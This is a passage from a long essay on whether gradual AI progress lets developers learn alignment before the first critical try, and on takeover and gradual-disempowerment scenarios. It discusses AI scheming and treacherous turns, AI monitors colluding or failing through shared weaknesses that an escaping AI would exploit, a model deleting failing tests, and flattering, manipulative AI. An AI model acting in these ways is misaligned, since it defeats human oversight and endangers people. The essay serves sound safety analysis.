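Even if developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, years of gradual progress would be worthless only if they could learn nothing useful beforehand. Christiano agrees that they must succeed on that try, but he thinks experiments and earlier failures can teach them how. A commenter under MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay that sets out the institute's case for expecting extinction, quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky often slides between saying developers must succeed the first time and saying they can't learn how beforehand.

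Harms, who defends Yudkowsky's position, makes the same distinction in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid heading for Earth so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft is still relevant, but a miss would be lethal and irreversible however closely the mission resembled earlier ones.

Having only one try is not alarming in itself. In Carlsmith's example, drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison. People drink it anyway, since that is very unlikely. People have also succeeded at hard technical projects the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in similar conditions with lower stakes. The danger of a first critical try at AI alignment therefore depends on how well developers can practise.

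One commenter under *The Problem* compared testing AI with testing other technologies. A crash test is good evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the one tested. Satellites are harder to test, since engineers can put each part in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity or easily reproduce years in orbit, and many satellites fail. A very capable AI poses another difficulty because it may know whether it has a real opportunity to take over. The commenter compared it to a satellite with one set of software for tests and another for launch, whose engineers may never test the launch software on the ground.

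In a similar comparison, MIRI says an employer learns nothing about whether a candidate would abuse power from watching them hold power in a board game. MIRI thinks any superintelligence would see the advantage of what Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

But *The Problem* also makes a stronger claim than this argument supports. It states that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't naturally appear in weaker, safer systems, and that developers will therefore face them with "no prior experience". Christiano rejects this stronger claim, which became the subject of a long dispute.

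### Yudkowsky's dragons

The dispute took place in August 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI risk. It began with a smaller point about how long AI will stay at human level. MIRI had argued that it won't stay there long, citing the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the same had not happened in chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming, where the change had taken several years or was still under way. Harms conceded that the text exaggerated, but he thought its main point was still right.

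Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, thought that the exaggeration affected the conclusion. If AI systems stay close to human level for some years, superintelligence will arrive in a world that already has those systems, and people will have seen for themselves that AI is a serious matter. For example, he thought MIRI's sentence about having no prior experience would be false if progress were gradual.

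Yudkowsky replied with the analogy of a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Its keepers can learn a great deal while it is small, but by the time it can defeat the city's army, they need to have correctly inferred how the large dragon will behave. He argued that this is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and that a hundred dragons with a hundred owners would present the same problem, because the owners would still have to predict the behavior of dragons that can destroy the city from what they saw when the dragons were too weak to do so.

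The analogy shows that there is a gap between safe and dangerous conditions and that crossing it carries some risk. Shlegeris accepted this but objected that Yudkowsky needed the stronger claim that the lessons will probably fail to carry over, which the analogy gives no reason to believe. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody tested it there. Anyone who says a safeguard will fail under new conditions has to explain what about those conditions would make it fail. The post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* similarly criticizes the dragon story for assuming the break between weak and strong AI that its readers wanted explained.

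Shlegeris did think the new conditions could matter if an AI is already working against its developers, because its good behaviour so far would then be weak evidence of how it will behave later. He called it foolish to give AI systems ever more power on the assumption that they will never abuse it just because they haven't yet. If the systems are not working against anyone, he saw much less reason to expect trouble when they become able to take over, so he aims to establish beforehand that they are not.

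### Which comes first, the wish or the ability?

Shlegeris's main argument is that before AI takes over, the systems have to start plotting against people and also become capable enough to win. In Yudkowsky's story, both changes happen at once, when the dragon grows up, but they could happen at quite different levels of capability. A single person, for example, is clever enough to plot against others but not to overpower humanity.

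| Order of events | What it would allow | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI plots long before it could win | People catch plots by weak systems and test remedies on them | The remedies may not work on much more capable systems |
| AI becomes better than people at everything long before it plots | Very capable AI that isn't plotting helps to solve alignment | The systems may be of little use for this work, or people may wrongly believe that they aren't plotting |
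| Both happen at about the same level | Little of either | The first serious plot may succeed |

Shlegeris saw no strong argument that AI would start plotting a takeover only when it became able to succeed, especially if developers work to prevent one. The speed of progress determines how much time developers would have between those two points. If plotting starts two generations of models before AI could win, and developers produce a generation every year, they have two years to study the plotting. If AI research speeds up until a generation takes a month, they have two months.

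Another participant replied that the first order helps only if plotting begins far below the level needed to win, since only weak systems are easy to catch. But then the systems that people learned from would differ greatly from the ones that matter, and the lessons might not carry over. Shlegeris answered that developers can work upwards, testing remedies on systems progressively closer to the dangerous ones. For example, they could build realistic but fake opportunities to seize power and see which models take them. The other participant doubted that such a trap would fool a superintelligence, but it might fool a system two steps below one.

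The line between being unable and able to take over is also blurred. Carlsmith notes that there may be a succession of systems, each a little more likely than the last to succeed if it tried. An AI willing to gamble might therefore try when it had a 1% chance, and 99 times out of 100, people would survive and learn from the attempt. That would be one of the great benefits of gradual progress, but it would reveal only the AIs willing to take such risks. If developers then trained new models until the attempts stopped, they could make the mistake Carlsmith described with warning shots, and believe they had aligned a model that was only waiting for better odds.

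The same difficulty affects the choice between the rows of the table, because developers could safely give the systems important work only if they knew that plotting had not begun. Shlegeris's distinction shows that Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't follow from the dragon story alone, but people can make full use of the distinction only if they can tell which situation they are in. As Pachocki warned, reading a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI has mainly relied on for this, is becoming less dependable.

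### Twenty-four changes

Yudkowsky then illustrated with numbers why he expects the lessons to fail. In his example, 24 things change between the conditions in which people can observe a failure and those in which a failure kills them. Twelve have earlier, milder versions that attentive researchers notice. Researchers think of another six in advance and create them in the laboratory to study them. They miss the remaining six. Two thirds of the solutions they developed and tested under safe conditions survive those six changes, but the other third fail and everyone dies.

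He meant this version to be generous, because it assumes that researchers look hard for problems and that nobody proceeds until the solutions appear to work. He thought such a society was impossible.

Other participants disputed the figure of 24. One asked what the changes might be and suggested some: people lose the ability to catch an AI that is pretending to be aligned, the AI learns to design molecular machines, or an AI that supervises others starts to have reasons to collude with them. The participant argued that if progress is gradual, these should happen one at a time, and people could deal with each before the next. Yudkowsky accepted these examples and added more, including that AI becomes smarter than any individual, then smarter than all of humanity, and that each generation of models writes the next. He asked whether Shlegeris really expected such thresholds to be far enough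 apart that only one thing would be broken at any time.

The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* presents this argument as an exchange between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that engineers on land build machines that work in aircraft and submarines. The pessimist asks whether the machines would also work in space, or inside the sun. Neither comparison settles the argument, because the two disagree about how different the new conditions will be.

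Evidence from existing models might help settle the question. Yudkowsky pointed to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. He asked how many new failures Shlegeris would need to see before expecting another. Shlegeris answered that this kind of cheating was a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it years earlier. He would change his mind if every tenfold increase in the computing power behind models brought strange new behaviour that researchers could not have found in weaker models even by looking.

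Shlegeris also described how developers could rehearse for a more capable model. They could deliberately make the training signal worse, so that an existing model can cheat more easily, and check whether their remedies still work. He thought that if the remedies kept working in such tests while developers moved slowly towards AI that could replace AI researchers, they would probably still work after one more tenfold increase. He added that companies will probably be "wildly more reckless" than this.

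Yudkowsky replied that people die if they fail to draw one crucial conclusion, even if the evidence for it was available. By this stage, the two were largely answering different questions. Shlegeris was asking whether careful people could cross the gap if progress were gradual, and he gave good reasons to think they might. Yudkowsky was predicting what real companies would do. OpenAI's three missed warnings in the summer of 2026 support Yudkowsky's pessimism about how companies would behave, but they don't show that people who acted on what they saw would fail.

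### How many safeguards have to hold?

One participant questioned the last step of Yudkowsky's illustration, asking why everyone should die if two thirds of the solutions work. Suppose several monitors watch an AI for signs of bad intentions, and people shut it down if any of them raises an alarm. The AI then has to get past all of them, so one working monitor is enough.

To illustrate how much depends on this, suppose there are five safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of holding on the first critical try. These numbers are not estimates of any real system.

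| How the safeguards work | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All five have to hold, and failures are independent | (2/3)⁵ | 13% |
| Any one is enough, and failures are independent | 1 − (1/3)⁵ | 99.6% |
| They all hold or all fail together | 2/3 | 67% |

The safeguards are equally good in each case, but the result ranges from probable disaster to near-certain success. Yudkowsky's conclusion is closest to the first row, because he assumes that each failed solution gives the AI a way to escape. The participant who objected was thinking of the second row.

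Real safeguards probably combine these cases. Monitors can back one another up, but detection and shutdown both have to work, because no number of monitors will help if nobody has the authority to shut the system down. Making the safeguards independent is even harder. Five monitors that all read the model's written reasoning will fail together if the model stops writing down its real reasons, and five that run on copies of the same model may share its blind spots. An AI trying to escape its safeguards will look for such shared weaknesses. If there is a 10% chance that some unforeseen change defeats all five safeguards at once, and they otherwise behave as in the second row, the chance of success falls from 99.6% to about 90%. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would hardly raise it.

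Gradual progress helps most with this last problem. If developers have time to build safeguards that work on different principles, and to learn from small incidents which ones tend to fail together, they can move closer to the second row, but they still have to do so before the first critical try.

### What would a few years with human-level AI be worth?

Shlegeris thought that people could use a period with human-level AI to study the systems and find out when serious misalignment arises and what prevents it. They could also have the systems do alignment research and tasks too sensitive to give to a superintelligence, such as guarding against one. The systems might be misaligned themselves, but people could probably keep them under control, which would be much harder with a superintelligence. Redwood specialises in control, meaning methods for using an AI safely even if it is trying to cause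 harm.

In the discussion under *The Problem*, Harms asked whether a three-year window of work with near-human AI would change the conclusion. Shlegeris answered that it would make the analysis much more complicated, and that having done it, he thought a takeover looked about three times less likely. This is one researcher's judgement, and he didn't show how he reached it. He also doesn't count on having three years. His median guess for the time between near-human AI and systems that are much harder to contain was about 18 months, which he said was more an impression than a precise view. Overall, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

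Greenblatt explained in more detail how a short period could be enough. He imagined AI systems that are better, but not vastly better, than the best human experts at AI research, safety research and most other work on a computer. He also assumed that they are very well aligned with what the company wants and do their best even on work that is hard to check. He guessed that the company might then have about 3 million years of AI labour available per year, equivalent to 60,000 researchers working at some 50 times human speed.

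If the company gave a fifth of this labour to alignment and the rest to making AI more capable, it would have about 12,000 such researchers on alignment. Each would do about eight years of work in two months, and about 25 years in six months. Greenblatt thought things would probably go well from there, unless takeoff was very fast or alignment research depended heavily on computing power. Computing power could be a limit because the systems might think 50 times faster than people without being able to run experiments 50 times faster.

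The main difficulty is Greenblatt's starting assumption that AI systems are already aligned well enough to do work nobody can easily check. A participant who works with MIRI found the reasoning close to circular for this reason. Greenblatt agreed that the assumption might be wrong. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that systems at that level would be scheming, which means hiding their aims while they wait for a chance to act on them. He put the chance that early alignment works and people successfully hand the remaining work over to AI at about 35%, with some further chance of success by other routes.

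The plan therefore replaces one hard step with two. People first have to make human-level systems trustworthy, and those systems then have to align their more capable successors. The first step is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because people can test human-level systems, probably contain them, and try again. But a mistake in the first step could carry over unnoticed into the second. If the systems were scheming, they could produce research that looked sound but contained a flaw, and the company would discover it only when it relied on the result.

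According to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky believes that people would be doomed even if they paused for ten years with AGI to help them. Another defender of MIRI's position argued that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage, because the same AI labour will also speed up capabilities research, which companies have stronger incentives to pursue. The same person also thought that the hopes for the window, such as breakthroughs in reading AI minds or a last-moment pause, would tend to fail together, so having many of them was less reassuring than it seemed. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI are weak evidence against the argument about incentives, since they show that a company will sometimes slow its capabilities work, at least for a few weeks.

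### Collier and Harms on "more than one shot"

In her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier wrote that people will have "more than one shot at the goal" if progress is continuous, even at a fairly fast pace.

Harms found this puzzling and tried to state the best argument for it. In a role-playing game, players build up their skills by fighting weak enemies before they meet the strongest one. Developers might similarly fail many times with weaker AI and become good enough to succeed with every system for which failure would be catastrophic. Harms saw some truth in this, and thought people would benefit from long, slow exposure to AI that isn't yet very dangerous, provided it didn't make them complacent. But he argued that the extra attempts are at related and probably easier goals, so people still get only one attempt at the goal itself. An AGI that tries to take over and fails may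 teach people something useful, but they still won't have experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

Collier replied that Harms's definition assumed his conclusion, since she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. If the outcome also depends on the world a system faces, there is no fixed level of intelligence at which takeover becomes possible. A system that could have overpowered everyone in 2025 might fail in a world that had spent several years using other AI to strengthen its defences.

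Harms is right about what counts as a shot, because earlier practice doesn't ensure that people would survive a takeover attempt by a system capable of succeeding. Collier's reply matters more for the timing, since it means that people can postpone the first critical try by making the world harder to conquer, and might avoid it altogether for some systems. They also disagree less about certainty than it first appeared. Harms accepted that the book doesn't prove everyone would die, because nobody knows how good alignment methods will be when someone first builds a superintelligence. Collier said she had never meant that gradual progress guarantees safety, only that there is a strong case that it might be enough.

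Matthew Barnett went further in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, denying that there would be any single system people have to get right. He compared AI with genetically enhanced people. If the technology kept improving, they would eventually surpass everyone else in every respect, but nobody would create a single "superhuman" who then seized the world. Enhanced people would gradually gain responsibility and wealth, and at each stage others could notice problems and correct them in the next generation. Barnett expects AI to gain influence in the same way.

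But Barnett also accepted that the enhanced people would at some point be able to take control by force if they acted together, though he thought they were more likely to rise through ordinary economic and political means. Once they could do that, everyone else's safety would depend on what they chose to do, which is what defines a critical try. Spreading power among many agents changes which agents, and how many, would have to turn against humanity.

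### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

In his essay, Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage over humanity, each with its own first critical try. They differ in whether one AI or several would have to act, whether the AIs would have to coordinate, and how close together in time their actions would have to be.

| Who could disempower humanity | Example | How far gradual progress helps |
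|---|---|---|
| One AI, without help from other AI agents | An AI copies and improves itself faster than anyone can respond | A great deal, if power stays widely spread and defences keep improving |
| Several AI agents that coordinate | The AI systems that guard computer networks join the one they were meant to stop | Less, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Several that act within a short period, without coordinating | A war gives many AI agents a reason to seize power at once | Least, because blocking communication doesn't prevent it and there is little time to react |
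| Several that act over a long period, without coordinating | One AI escapes and spreads in one country, and months later another does so elsewhere | More, because people can deal with the first before the second begins |

A gradual takeoff makes the first kind much less likely, because it tends to keep rivals close behind the leader. Carlsmith thinks people should aim to ensure that no AI system can ever take over alone, and that this is possible. He warns that this would be difficult if an AI could gain power very quickly or started far ahead, which is why he finds some kinds of intelligence explosion so frightening.

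What counts as one AI also matters. Carlsmith treats copies of the same model as a single agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world, so a company running a million such copies would have one agent, however widely it spread them. Copies that each pursued only their own success would count as separate agents.

The usual way to prevent one AI from taking over is to have other AIs keep it in check, which makes it more dangerous if the AIs coordinate. People may need a superintelligent AI to protect their computers from a superintelligent hacker, another to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they can't understand, and an AI-run military to defend them against someone else's. No single system could then defeat the rest, but together they might hold nearly all the power. Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues without slowing, some group of AI agents will probably reach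 this position eventually.

He does not consider it inevitable. People could guard partly with ordinary software whose properties they can verify, or with AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own. They could also keep AI agents from communicating without supervision, which he thinks could be an important defence while the agents are only somewhat superhuman. The message board that agents built before the Hugging Face attack showed how hard this can be even with less capable agents.

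Agents that never communicate could still act at the same time if the same event gave them all a reason to. A war or natural disaster might weaken human institutions so much that many agents saw a better chance of success. One visible rebellion could have the same effect, since other agents might want to share in a victory or might expect their own position to worsen if the rebellion failed. Carlsmith quotes Christiano's description of such a cascade, in which a few automated systems fail after a local shock, their failure enlarges the shock, and more systems fail. A slow takeoff would give people years to prepare for such a crisis but would not slow the crisis itself, and by then the economy and the armed forces might rely on far more AI agents.

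When agents act over a long period, time helps people more directly. If a second escape comes six months after the first, people may have regained full control by then, but a few days might not be enough. This holds only if they notice the first escape and can still spare the effort to contain it. Otherwise, a long period is more dangerous than a short one, because even loosely related failures have time to add up.

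Carlsmith describes what AI agents could do in all four cases, but says little about how likely they are to do it. The kinds that are harder to prevent also require more to go wrong. The first kind requires only one misaligned agent, but the others require a whole group to turn against people, which is more plausible if developers train their agents in similar ways.

Developers also need to succeed after the first critical try. Carlsmith points out that people may not know when that try is happening, and that a more powerful system may follow and pose the same danger. If developers build ten such systems in a row, and each has an independent 5% chance of turning against them, the chance that all ten behave well is about 60%. However, the risks might not be independent, and a system that had proved trustworthy could help people check the next one. A slower takeoff would give them more time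 between systems to do that.

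## Can people lose control of events without any sudden takeover?

In all four of Carlsmith's cases, AI agents eventually act to take power from people. Some writers think people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. People would gradually hand over work and decisions to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until they could no longer take them back. If these writers are right, slow progress gives little protection against losing control.

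### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano gave an early account of this danger in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He described two ways things could go badly if developers fail to make AI do what its users intend. Both differ from the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, which he thought was probably wrong.

The first arises because some goals are much easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. They can't rely on trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps people much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are hard to measure.

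Institutions already depend on such measurements. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it. Christiano expects powerful AI to find more and more ways to lower the count without preventing crime, including hiding failures and manipulating citizens. Companies would similarly profit by deceiving customers and capturing regulators. Investors trying to do good with their money would have advisers who merely persuaded them that they were succeeding.

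At first, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to do this, and that AI would pursue a measurable target of its own. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, since they would be getting richer for a while and the changes would resemble ordinary lobbying. Christiano expects popular reform movements but thinks they would be poorly directed. A country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

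His second danger is that training may produce AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Developers keep the systems that perform well and seem honest and helpful, but a system seeking influence would behave that way too. Once AI systems can outthink people, the monitors will also have to be AI, and they may seek influence themselves. Influence-seeking systems could therefore spread through the economy by being useful, until a war or disaster set off the cascade of failures that Carlsmith quotes. They could also take control without violence. Military leaders might one day find that their automated forces ignore orders.

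How long people would have to respond is uncertain. In the comments, Carl Shulman argued that Christiano's first scenario was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, he said, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano accepted that the period might look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps a year after things went wrong. He had focused on that period because he thought it held the last chances to prevent disaster. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The slow decline he describes is therefore an early stage of a faster disaster, and it happens only if alignment fails.

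### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People deliberately steer these institutions when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

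If AI does the work instead, the second influence disappears. The first also weakens, since a strike doesn't work when nobody needs the strikers' labour. Institutions that already reward harmful behaviour, such as misleading advertising, could use AI to pursue it more effectively. Because institutions affect one another, losing influence over one makes it harder to correct losses elsewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American output, and that about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because they do work that someone else wants. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI may be able to do those other tasks as well. People would then have less reason to train for work they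 expected AI to take over, which would speed up their replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from 90% to 20%. They could then buy more than twice as much as before of anything whose price hadn't changed. But they would be bidding for land and energy against buyers with four times their resources, and might be able to afford less of both. Relative disempowerment could therefore become absolute even while output was rising.

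Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their communities tended to die out too. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems wrote, passed on and responded to much of the world's culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training material for later models. A short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

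#### A government that no longer taxes wages

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. A rentier state can use this money to keep the army and the elite loyal, so it depends less on everyone else.

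Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 70 from wages and 30 from many different companies. If a tenth of the workforce emigrates, the government loses 7% of its revenue. AI then replaces most workers and the economy grows. The government now raises 150 units, 5 from wages and 29 from each of five AI companies. Losing a tenth of the remaining workers would cost it about 0.3% of its revenue, but losing one AI company would cost it about 19%. The government now has much more reason to listen to the companies than to the workers.

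People without wages still need an income, so the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. This would be humane and sensible, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs them and so has less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the remedy for the economy relies on the state.

Further losses could follow, even if elections continued. Spending on schools would no longer pay for itself through higher tax revenue later. The companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win laws that favour more automation. If people protested, AI surveillance could identify the organisers early, and automated police would not refuse orders as human officers sometimes do.

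None of this requires an AI that wants power. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a government will neglect people once it no longer needs their work. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. These examples suggest that votes, laws and habits give people some protection even when the government doesn't need their work, although pensioners live in states that still depend on other people, most of whom expect to retire. Kulveit and colleagues show that AI could remove one important support for responsive government, but not how responsive governments would remain without it.

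### Many small harms and one collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow route to catastrophe that she calls accumulative risk. Many smaller harms from AI build up and make each other worse, and institutions break down. Society becomes less and less able to absorb shocks, until one causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this with climate change, in which no single emission matters much. She calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

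Her scenario, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

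An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the economic losses lead to riots. After years of disinformation, people are too divided and distrustful to work together to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack, but the earlier harms have removed much of what this one needed to recover.

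Kasirzadeh's scenario ends abruptly, although its harms build up slowly. The institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never collapse, and might even reduce crime and raise output while taking less and less account of what people want. The two cases therefore need different measures. Backup power and better computer security could prevent much of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they would do little for citizens whose government no longer needed them.

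| Danger | What people lose first | Does it require misaligned AI? | How it might end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI optimises what people can measure | The ability to tell whether things are going well | Yes | Human intentions no longer shape events |
| AI systems seek influence | Control over systems they rely on | Yes | Many systems fail together, or quietly stop obeying |
| Gradual disempowerment | The leverage that comes from being needed | No, though critics disagree | Institutions keep working but no longer serve people |
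| Accumulative risk | The ability to recover from shocks | No | A further shock causes a lasting collapse |

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so trouble in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but economies and supply chains recovered from it, so it doesn't support the claim that a global collapse would be permanent. She would need a separate argument for that, and her scenario mostly shows how recovery could become difficult.

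### Would people fight back?

People in these scenarios do surprisingly little to prevent the harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh's paper and Kulveit's for this. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers both papers technologically deterministic, meaning that AI advances and society changes in response but does little to alter AI's course. He says that their feedback loops only ever make matters worse. He thinks people would argue, organise and fight over AI, and could slow its spread, redirect it or reverse it.

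He begins with the fact that people act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not they are accurate. Depositors who think a sound bank will fail can ruin it by all withdrawing their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, the political effects may be much the same as if AI were responsible.

Beliefs can then lead to organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in hunger strikes against AI companies, and in attempts to corrupt training data. This time, the affected workers include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He imagines a political conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the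 technology, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it.

Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has traditionally protected workers and regulated markets, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Early decisions can have lasting effects too. The Union's victory in the American Civil War, for example, helped a single railway gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Jedlička therefore expects several paths and doubts the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

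His last group of mechanisms is psychological. He cites a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and he expects some people to become attached to AI and defend it. Others may show reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. These opposite reactions could contribute to the same political conflict.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI disrupt society enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before anyone builds such an AI. A prediction of disempowerment might then alarm people into preventing it.

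His charge that the two papers ignore correction is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and democratic reform, and explain why they think each could shift the burden elsewhere. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and both give organised conflict much less attention than it deserves.

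Jedlička doesn't estimate it either. He acknowledges that his framework is not a complete predictive model and that he hasn't worked out when each mechanism would be decisive. His examples show that people resist new technology, but it is harder to show that they succeed, and he notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before any revolt.

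The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that kind of leverage shrinks as AI improves, so a movement that would have won in the early years might lose later. Jedlička's mechanisms are therefore most reassuring if people object early. California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows that public institutions can react quickly when AI agents break into computers. But a slow fall in workers' share of income has no single culprit, so it is less likely to provoke such a response.

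#### Why voters, firms and courts might not correct course

Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice that they were losing control and still fail to stop it. A firm that kept its human staff would lose business to cheaper rivals, even if its managers disliked the overall trend. Voters would enjoy better services and might prefer to keep them. They would also learn much of what they knew about politics through AI, and companies that profited from automation would pay to influence politics. A government that considered slowing down would worry about foreign competitors.

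Courts can correct only what the law forbids, and it is generally lawful to replace a worker with a machine. A judge can order compensation for a broken contract but has no obvious remedy for a whole population's loss of bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems helped to write and interpret the law, it could become so complicated that people could not use it without AI.

People sometimes overcome these obstacles when they arise in other problems. A law that binds every firm removes the disadvantage of acting alone, and a treaty could do the same for countries. The argument holds only if competition is strong enough, for long enough, that such laws and treaties repeatedly fail. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this pressure but do not estimate its strength.

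### Would aligned AI advisers help?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes the most detailed objection to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that their scenario makes little sense if AI is well aligned. The notes point out that people would still own the companies, so if AI systems earned no wages, the income from their work would go to human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can make more copies. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

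On this view, most people could lose economic power, but the owners would keep it. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate an agreement, and AI could help them keep it. The critic guesses that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

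Others expect people to lose control even with aligned AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, regards this as the default outcome if developers align AI with its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks people would voluntarily give AI more and more power, and would be unlikely to survive for long once AI controlled the future. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that ordinary competition still creates a race to the bottom even if everyone has a perfectly aligned personal AI.

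Suppose a company director asks an honest adviser whether to replace the staff with AI. The adviser might explain that people will lose political influence if every company does this, but that the company will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. Both could be true, and the director would probably replace the staff. Good advice helps most when a few parties can make a binding agreement, so the critic's argument works better for national leaders than for thousands of competing firms.

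The word "aligned" also leaves open whose wishes the AI follows. Government systems that obeyed the president would greatly increase one person's power. If the systems served the state as an institution instead, officials might end up approving decisions that none of them had made. An AI that gave its users what they wanted from day to day might never tell them things they didn't want to hear.

The critic's strongest version of the thesis relies on this last possibility. In this scenario, about twenty leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the belief that AI systems deserve resources for their own projects. Some people still buy truthful AI and protect their wealth, but they become a shrinking minority. The critic found this scenario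 more convincing than expected. It requires AI that is only partly aligned, which misleads its users but doesn't try to seize power.

It is doubtful that AI would stay partly aligned for long. Like Shulman, the critic expects people to have very large numbers of AI systems work on alignment. Either the systems would make progress and become steadily more trustworthy, or they would be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which brings back the older danger of an AI that seeks power. This argument is a good reason to expect a shorter period of drift, but it assumes that people want truthful AI and will pay for it, and most customers in the story above don't.

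Like Hanson, the critic suggests leaving most of the work until later, when people could also use better AI to do it. The case for waiting is stronger here than for a sudden takeover, since no single failure would be fatal. But while people waited, they would lose leverage they might need, so the argument does not justify waiting to protect elections, independent courts or the right to organise.

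### Existential catastrophe or ordinary political failure?

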